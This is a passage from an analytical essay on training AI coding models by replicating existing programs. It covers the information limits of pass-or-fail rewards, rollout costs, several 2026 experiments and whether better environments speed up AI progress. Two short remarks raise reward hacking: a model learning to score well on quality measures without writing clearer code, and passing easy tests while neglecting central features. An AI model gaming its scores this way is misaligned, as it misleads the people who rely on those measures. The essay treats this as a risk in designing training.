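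A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that MirrorCode's programs need little design. The reader saw them as collections of standard functions, each with many examples in the training data, so a model can rebuild them one small piece at a time. A toolkit with more than 40 commands fits that description. The objection applies less well to the interpreters and other tightly connected programs in the two benchmarks, but these are often the ones that models failed to rebuild. For example, none of the nine models on ProgramBench could rebuild FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter.

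Builders could add a measure of code quality to the grader. Snorkel AI hosts a leaderboard for a benchmark that tracks how code deteriorates over successive stages of a project. The leaderboard reports automatic measures of bloat and verbosity alongside the share of stages solved. GPT-6 Astra had the highest strict solve rate among the leading entries, at about 16%. Using such measures in training would bring back some of the judgment that replication was supposed to avoid, since someone must decide how much bloat is too much. A model could also learn to score well on the measures without writing clearer code.

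### One score after a very long rollout

Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cited earlier, also estimates how much less RL teaches a model per token than pretraining does. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a trained model finds most text fairly predictable, so each token late in pretraining supplies perhaps 3 bits. A pass-or-fail score supplies a single bit for the whole rollout, which is 0.0001 bits per token for a rollout of 10,000 tokens and a millionth of a bit per token for a rollout of a million.

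A pass-or-fail score carries a full bit of information only when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 2%, about the lowest that Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept, it carries an average of 0.14 bits, because the model nearly always fails and the result is rarely a surprise.

Month-long tasks provide the least information for their length, because a longer rollout still produces only one score. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." Taken literally, this is too pessimistic, since Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours for gotree, not weeks. A lab can also run many rollouts at once, though each bit still takes a great deal of compute.

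Replication tasks could provide more than 1 bit of information because they have hundreds of tests. If the grader returns the number of tests passed, a task with 770 tests has 771 possible scores, which could carry at most log₂(771), or about 9.6 bits. For gotree's 2,001 tests, the limit is about 11 bits. This is an improvement of at most a factor of ten or so, while Ord puts the gap at around a million.

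In practice the gain would be smaller. Failures often share a cause, and the model can't tell from a single total which part of its work was at fault. The copy of gomplate, for example, failed 126 tests because six groups of functions were missing. Yang and colleagues add that the share of tests passed is an unreliable measure of how much of a program works. A model trained on it might learn to pass easy tests and neglect a central feature that only a few tests cover.

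A better reply to Ord is that bits differ in value, which Ord accepts. Much of what a model can learn from a web page is trivial, such as the exact wording of a comment. Ord also stresses that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn, and that RL has clearly produced large gains in mathematics and programming. His explanation is that RL makes a model much better at the skills it trains but adds little breadth. In DeepMind's early work on Atari games, training on one game usually made a model worse at learning another. If Ord is right, the missing breadth would have to come from the variety of the tasks, which is what Mechanize was counting on, but each addition would require a great many tokens.

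At the gotree run's retail price of $251 per rollout, a group of 64 rollouts would cost about $16,000, or 33 times the $480 that Erdil and colleagues expected a lab to spend on one task in one training run. Filling 10,000 years with month-long tasks took the least construction labor of the options considered earlier, but running one such group on each of the 550,000 tasks would cost about $8.8 billion in compute. It is unclear whether newer models will reduce the cost. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1 on the same MirrorCode tasks, while GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5.

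## Does training on such tasks produce general skills and faster progress?

Spending billions of dollars on rollouts would make sense only if the resulting skills carried over to other work. Nobody has published an experiment on that scale. Several groups ran much smaller experiments in 2026, and one used RL on tasks that fit the definition of replication training.

### Putting back a missing feature

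In September 2026, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, took existing programs, removed a working feature from each, and trained a model to put it back. In one example, the missing code filtered out hidden files depending on a user's setting. AI agents built the tasks, with the program's source code as their only material:

1. An agent picks a feature that a user or another program can call and whose results are observable. It deletes the code behind the feature and adjusts the rest of the program to make a sensible starting point. The original code becomes the reference solution.
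2. The agent writes a specification of the required behavior and leaves the internal design open.
3. An agent runs the original on ordinary and unusual inputs and turns the results into tests. It then removes any demand that the specification doesn't make, such as the exact wording of an error message.
4. The pipeline runs the tests in six fresh containers. They have to fail both times on the program with the feature missing, and pass all four times on the original.
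5. One agent hunts for leftover traces of the deleted code. Another attempts the task four times, and a reviewing agent checks whether the tests judged those attempts correctly. Finally, a frontier model makes several attempts, and the task survives only if some pass and some fail.

This left 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 codebases. The researchers used them to train MiMo-V2.5, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, with 32 rollouts per task, each scored pass or fail. The model's pass rate rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks in existing codebases, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The share of ProgramBench programs on which it passed at least 95% of the tests rose from 4.5% (9 programs) to 21.5% (43 programs).

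The ProgramBench result is the most interesting for Mechanize's argument. After practicing restoring single features in working codebases, the model became much better at building whole programs from scratch. This is evidence that RL on these tasks helps. But the experiment had no comparison run that used the same compute on other coding practice, such as ordinary bug fixes, so it doesn't show that copying existing behavior teaches more.

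Ye and colleagues also varied the training set:

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Held-out CodeMidas tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| About 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |

Training on the 3,000 filtered tasks beat training on the 8,000 unfiltered ones on both measures in the table and on a third benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Even 1,000 filtered tasks did slightly better than the 8,000 on the two measures in the table. The unfiltered set had skipped the cleaning, the container checks and all the trial attempts, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered most. Still, it supports what Mechanize tells its engineers about how much work goes into checking a task.

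The effect of quantity is less clear. The first 1,000 tasks produced about two-thirds of the DeepSWE gain. The scores for 3,000 and 5,545 tasks differ by 2.65 points, which is about three tasks if DeepSWE has 113, as it did in another 2026 evaluation. The batch size was 32, and the published curves stop at step 70. If a batch means 32 tasks, no run drew more than 2,240 tasks, so the model could train on either of the two larger sets without repeating any. The run with 1,000 tasks would have used up its set at about step 31, and its reported score on the held-out tasks comes from step 30. On that reading, the experiment is decent evidence that new tasks beat repeated ones, but weak evidence about going beyond 3,000.

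The June essay predicted that models would learn to work carefully and catch their own mistakes. MiMo-V2.5 changed modestly in this direction. Late in training it made about 40 searches and file reads before its first edit, up from 27, and ran an average of 2.5 different checks after its last edit, up from 2.0. On ProgramBench the number of checks barely rose, from 0.93 to 0.99.

### Learning whole programs by imitation

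Two other groups built tasks closer to Mechanize's original proposal, in which the model rebuilds an entire program. Both had a stronger model attempt the tasks and then fine-tuned a smaller one to imitate the attempts, instead of using RL.

In *MindForge*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) turned 562 command-line programs into environments and collected 1,001 attempts by the Chinese model GLM-5.2. They kept attempts that finished and compiled, without testing whether the copies behaved correctly. Training Qwen3.6-27B to imitate these attempts raised the share of ProgramBench tests it passed from 37.98% to 49.51%. The model also improved on seven other software benchmarks. Its success rate rose from 47% to 78% at translating programs from C to Rust, and from 1.8% to 15.9% on DeepSWE.

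This is broad transfer from a small amount of data, but the trained model also worked much longer, using about 58 million tokens per ProgramBench task compared with 10 million before training. Mechanize would fairly count persistence as one of the skills it wanted. A comparison at equal token budgets would still be useful, because a lab could get some of the same benefit without this training by telling the model to keep going.

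*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger and less encouraging experiment. The researchers used agents to build 1,648 whole-program environments, each with a compiled original and, on average, 404 tests. They collected attempts by a DeepSeek model, selected them by the share of tests passed, and fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on the selected attempts. The average share of ProgramBench tests passed rose from 34.87% to 42.84%, but the share of programs that the model almost completed fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

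That fall is only from seven programs to three, so chance might explain it. But there was also a fall at a lower threshold, which more programs met. The share of programs on which the model passed at least 75% of the tests dropped from 18% before training to 9.5% after. Training seems to have improved the poor copies and made good ones rarer. This is an awkward result for replication training, which is meant to teach a model to finish the job exactly.

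A better workflow helped far more than training did. In one ProgramGym workflow, separate sessions study the original program, write the code, and compare the copy with the original, for up to five rounds of writing. With this workflow, the untrained model passed 55.71% of tests and the trained model passed 56.25%. So a well-organized process could provide most of what the model learned from fine-tuning. RL might have done better, because imitating a stronger model can teach only what that model already does, and polished attempts give the smaller model few examples of its own mistakes to learn from.

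### Variety, depth and transfer

The May essay attributed narrow skills to narrow training data but offered no experiment that held the algorithm fixed and changed the environments. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) came close to running one in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They trained small Qwen models by RL in one of five simple environments and tested them in the other four. Training the 7B model in a simulated household raised its score there by 65 points and its average score in the other four by 3 points. Training it in a grid world lowered its average in the other environments by 3 points and cut its score on a simulated shopping site from 28.6 to 10.3. Training on a mixture of environments gave good results across environments, as the founders would have expected.

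*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses in unfamiliar environments, but some training environments transferred much better than others. The best ones gave the model a lot of information to process and required long plans. Realism mattered less. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, helped a model in a simulated science laboratory more than training in a realistic household did. Rebuilding a large program also involves a lot of information and long plans, so this finding indirectly supports choosing replication tasks, although the researchers didn't test tasks of that kind.

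Researchers use the term "environment scaling" for several different things, so claims about the number of environments need some care. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building environments with new rules. *EnvFactory* (2026) studies the third for models that call software tools. Scores on unfamiliar tool-use tasks rose at three model sizes as the training set grew from 50 environments to 75 and then 85. The second gain was smaller, which the researchers interpreted as diminishing returns, but the second step also added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

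*Echoverse*, a paper by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft, compares adding training attempts with adding environments. The researchers built 12 training environments for an agent that operates web applications, including imitations of a bank, an email service and a lodging site. They trained a 9B model, mostly by having it imitate GPT-5.4. Going from 6,400 to 20,000 training attempts in the same environments barely changed its results on one benchmark of live websites (54.8% to 55.6%) and slightly lowered them on another. Adding environments continued to help. This fits Mechanize's view that variety is what is scarce, though 12 environments are far fewer than the thousands it envisions.

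The same researchers argue that the depth of an environment matters more than the number. In a deep environment, early actions have consequences later, as when a booking changes which dates are free. They trained one version of the model on deep imitations of two websites and another on shallow ones, then tested both on the real sites:

| | Allrecipes | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 48% |
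| Shallow environments | 75% | 48% |
| Deep environments | 85% | 65% |

With a few dozen test tasks per site, a 5-point difference amounts to one or two tasks, so the harm from shallow environments is uncertain. The gain on Hugging Face is more convincing. If it holds up, a lab can't avoid the cost of good environments by producing cheap ones in bulk, which is close to what the founders argued in August 2025. Pandya and colleagues also ran a small RL experiment on 353 tasks, which raised the score on held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%. The held-out tasks came from the same environments as the training tasks, so the result provides little evidence about transfer to new environments.

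CodeMidas, MindForge and ProgramGym show transfer only from one kind of programming to another, and Echoverse covers only the use of web applications. None of them tested whether practice with software improves legal analysis, management or research planning. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) tested transfer to mathematics in one small experiment. An 8B model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four coding environments did better on mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. However, mathematics is closely related to programming, and a program can check the answers.

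### Thousands of times too small

A person would need about one working day for each CodeMidas task, which seems reasonable given that the median reference solution adds or deletes 142 lines. At eight hours per task, the 5,545 tasks come to 44,360 hours, or about five continuous years. That is close to the six years the founders calculated for DeepSeek-R1, and about 1/2,000 of the 10,000 years they had in mind. If the training run drew only 2,240 tasks, the model practiced on about two years' worth.

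Whole programs increase the total, but not by enough. If each of ProgramGym's 1,648 programs took a person a month, the set would amount to about 137 years of work. A month is a generous estimate, because the researchers rate 1,492 of the programs as easy by size.

ProgramGym also gives a rough idea of how much suitable software exists. Its builders searched GitHub for projects in C, C++, Go and Rust with at least 200 stars. After removing duplicates and projects without build files or a clear license, they had 30,459. One month-long task from each would make about 560 years of practice, but many of the projects would fail to build or would need a display. Other languages and less popular projects would add more tasks, as would taking several features from each program, as CodeMidas did. Still, 10,000 years of long and varied tasks would require far more than the obvious supply of good open-source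 programs. The agents also used about 83 million tokens per environment, and cost was one reason the group stopped at 1,648 environments.

The public experiments therefore can't confirm or refute a claim about what happens at 10,000 years of practice. GPT-3's few-shot ability became impressive only at a scale that earlier models had not reached, and RL could behave the same way, or it could level off. A gain of several points from five years of practice is compatible with either outcome.

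### Would better environments cause a leap?

In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued against expecting AI progress to speed up once labs have good RL environments, in the Redwood Research essay cited earlier for its cost estimates. He was responding to others who had argued that RL had so far used very poor environments and that performance would jump when labs replaced them. Someone who accepts Mechanize's argument might also expect faster progress, since the phrase "GPT-3 moment" suggests a sudden change.

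Greenblatt agreed that better environments would drive much of the progress over the next year or two, but objected that they had probably driven much of the previous year's progress too. He argued that a steady trend in AI is made up of many advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. The trend would slow without them, so another one is no reason to expect it to speed up. He counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale and possibly generative pretraining.

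One reply is that labs had only just begun to take environment quality seriously, so the benefit was still to come. Greenblatt answered that the people and money for this work would come from other projects that were nearly as valuable, and that the trend already reflects labs' constant shifting of resources toward whatever looks best. He allowed that environments could be a much better investment than everything else, but saw no public evidence for it.

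He gave a similar answer to the suggestion that labs were mismanaging their largest training runs and would leap ahead once they fixed the problems. Labs keep moving to larger scales and new hardware, so they will probably keep making mistakes, and even a fourfold gain in effective compute would be worth only about half a year of progress. He also doubted that a rumored OpenAI advance in checking answers, associated with its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, would matter much for software, guessing that it was worth less than three months of progress there.

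The most serious objection is that AI systems could build their own environments, so better models would produce better training and then still better models. Greenblatt accepted that this could accelerate progress but expected it to happen gradually, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone. He guessed that building good ones alone would require models to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which he expected in "maybe like 3 years", or around late 2028.

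CodeMidas and ProgramGym appeared about a year after the essay, and in both, agents did nearly all the work of building each task. This is faster than the three-year figure suggests, but Greenblatt was thinking of agents creating a new class of high-quality environment with only suggestions from people. In these two projects, people designed the class, the pipeline and the filters, and agents produced the individual examples. The weak results from unfiltered CodeMidas tasks suggest that an agent's first attempt at building a task is often not good enough.

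One difficulty with Greenblatt's argument is that almost any advance can look like part of the trend afterwards. But it can be tested in one way. If better environments had caused a leap, measures of overall capability should have bent sharply upward after September 2025.

### The pace of progress since then

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the speedup to around April 2024, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more investment in RL, which is a point against treating trends as very stable. Greenblatt granted that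 reasoning models had probably produced somewhat faster progress in 2025, but didn't count this as a major break.

According to Epoch AI, though, the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, without the second acceleration that a leap would have produced. This fits Greenblatt's prediction.

However, the index can't isolate the effect of environments, because it measures what models can do, not how labs trained them. Between 2024 and 2026, labs bought more environments, but they also increased their compute, improved their algorithms and used AI for more of their research. A steady trend could mean that environments contributed little, or that they contributed a great deal while gains from other sources shrank, as one would expect on Greenblatt's view.

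The effects of compute and environments are especially hard to separate, because a lab that uses more compute for RL also needs more tasks to train on. To measure how much environments contribute, a lab would have to train the same pretrained model twice with the same RL compute, once on its 2024 environments and once on its 2026 ones. Ye and colleagues did something like this with 1,000 to 8,000 tasks, but no frontier lab has published such a comparison.
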